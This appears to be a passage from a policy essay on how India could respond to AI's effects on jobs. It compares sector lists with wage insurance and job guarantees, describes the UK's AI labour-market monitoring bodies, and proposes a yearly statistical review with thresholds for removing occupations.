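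The weakness of choosing sectors is that officials have to predict which ones will do well, and a list that is right in 2026 may be wrong by 2030. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and 16 Nobel laureates called for urgent work to understand AI's economic effects (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'We are driving in the fog'*). In the United States, which has far more data than India, AI's effects on the labour market so far "appear small and somewhat mixed" (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*).

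Officials may also choose a sector for its prestige. They might favor handloom or fine cooking, which represent India well at trade fairs, over nursing assistance or air-conditioner repair, even though these may offer more jobs or better pay. To guard against this, analysts could present each sector's employment, earnings and growth without its name, and officials could rank the sectors before learning which is which.

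General support goes to whoever loses work, so the government does not have to predict who that will be. One form is wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when someone who has lost a job takes a new one at lower pay. A US programme for workers aged 50 or over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade paid half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared people just above and below the minimum age. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the researchers estimate that the programme paid for itself.

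In India, a similar scheme would pay about 90,000 rupees a year, at 2017 prices, to someone who moved from the median professional's pay to the median service worker's. Insuring one million such people would cost about 90 billion rupees a year, nearly twice the allocation for Unity Malls. The scheme is unlikely to pay for itself as the US programme did, because India has few unemployment benefits to save on and many workers earn too little to owe income tax. It would also need records of earnings before and after the move, such as the payslips a software tester at a large company gets, which a potter or freelance guide usually doesn't have.

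For people without payslips, a guaranteed minimum of paid work may be more practical. In *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs* (2023), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar studied a reform that made India's rural job guarantee pay workers more reliably. Officials introduced the reform in randomly chosen areas first, and the study found that it raised the earnings of the households it served by 14%. Most of the gain came from other employers, who had to pay more once people had a reliable alternative. A similar guarantee might help a weaver refuse a merchant's low piece rate, which a GI cannot do.

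The evidence for training is weaker. McKenzie's review *How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries?* (2017) found that vocational courses raised employment by only about two percentage points on average. The UK government offers every adult free AI courses, some of which take less than 20 minutes. Its *Free AI training for all* reports that a million courses were delivered in the first several months, but this figure doesn't show whether anyone earned more afterwards.

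On this evidence, most of the money should go to general support, with small amounts for sectors that have a specific problem, such as imitations or a lack of foreign buyers. The commerce ministry can provide only the sector-specific support, so if it runs the whole exercise, the result will likely be a list of favoured sectors, whether or not that is the best policy.

### How the United Kingdom tracks AI and work

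The UK government set up an AI and the Future of Work Unit in January 2026 to research and monitor AI's effects on the economy and the labour market, and to advise when new policies were needed. Ministers also asked it to coordinate action across government, according to Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2026). A panel of experts from business, universities and trade unions supported the unit.

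On the day of the launch, the government published *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026), which lists what it intends to track, including what AI can do, how many businesses use it, how tasks and job advertisements change, who gains or loses, and which new occupations appear. The paper also warns that researchers have done little to check exposure scores against what later happened to workers.

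According to the assessment, hospitality has relatively low exposure to AI but accounted for 53% of UK job losses between October 2024 and August 2025. A ministry that had recommended hotel work because AI could not do it would have given young people poor advice, even though it was right about AI. The assessment also cites a study in which job advertisements for more exposed occupations fell after ChatGPT's release but returned to their original level after about 20 months. A government that removed occupations from an "AI-proof" list after one bad year might soon have had to put them back.

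The unit lasted less than five months as a separate body. In June it became part of the new AI Economics Institute, which the finance and technology ministries run jointly and the economist Simon Johnson chairs, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026). More than 20 large companies agreed to share data on how they use AI, and the institute took over the unit's arrangement to use LinkedIn data. The institute also plans regular indicators for officials by region, sector and type of worker. On 30 November a minister told Parliament that the institute would get an extra £23 million, according to UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026).

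The UK is studying how AI is affecting work across the whole economy and has not published a list of safe professions, whereas Goyal wants to identify safe professions so that India can promote them. The British institute is explicitly "not a policy-setting body", which gives its researchers less reason to defend a minister's choices. In India, the ministry that promotes exports would also judge which of its sectors are succeeding.

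The British approach has weaknesses too. The January assessment lists indicators but sets no threshold for government action, and its specific measures were still being developed. Company and LinkedIn data would also miss most of the people in Goyal's fields. India could copy the separation between research and policy, but it would need its household survey to reach weavers and street cooks.

### A yearly review

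India's review should begin with published criteria, so that nobody can change them later to keep a favourite sector on the list. The working definition could serve as those criteria. The PLFS is the obvious data source because it includes the self-employed. The statistics ministry should calculate the results and publish them on a fixed date each year.

Small occupations will be a problem. If the survey finds n workers in an occupation, chance alone makes the estimated number uncertain by roughly 1/√n. The uncertainty in the change between two separate annual samples is about √(2/n). For a 10% fall to stand out from chance at the usual 95% level:

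1.96 × √(2/n) < 0.10, so n must be at least 769

The survey would need more than this in practice, because it interviews people in clusters and neighbours often do the same work. With only 100 tour guides in each sample, the number of guides could appear to fall by a quarter even if it had not changed. The ministry could combine several years of data or interview extra people in craft and tourist districts. The proposed Indian task survey would show changes in the work before they affect employment.

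The review should also compare each occupation with others that pay similar wages and have little exposure to AI. Suppose cooks' real earnings rise by 1% over two years while the comparison group's rise by 7%. Cooks have fallen about 6% behind, although they earn more than before. If cooks' earnings fall by 8% and the comparison group's by 7%, a weak economy is the more likely cause. However, displaced office workers may lower pay in both groups, and the comparison would then understate AI's effect.

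The thresholds below are a starting point. Officials could choose others, as long as they do so before seeing the results.

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| Jobs or real earnings are more than 5% behind the comparison group | Mark the occupation "under review" and publish the figures |
| The gap is still more than 5% a year later | Remove it, unless there is clear evidence of another cause |
| The survey includes too few workers to tell | Mark it "unknown" |
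| An AI-controlled machine becomes cheaper than the workers it could replace | Review the occupation at once, before any job losses |
| Typical earnings are below a published minimum | Stop recommending the occupation to newcomers, whatever the cause |

If more than half of a sector's workers are in occupations that the review has removed, the sector should come off the list as well.

When the government removes a sector from the list, it should stop recommending the work and end any subsidy for attracting newcomers, but keep helping people already in the sector, who will need that help more if AI is reducing their income. If removal ended this help too, every trade association would have good reason to fight the removal of its sector, and ministers would find it easier to leave the list unchanged.

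Even with the review, students would need to treat the list with caution. Someone who starts a three-year hotel-management course in mid-2027 will graduate in 2030, and a five-year judgement made in late 2026 expires in 2031, so it would cover only about the first year of that person's career. Each entry should show when the judgement was made and when it expires, and careers advisers should give students the reasons behind it. A student who knows that hotel reception is at risk because guests can check themselves in can watch for that change and choose a course that also teaches cooking or management.
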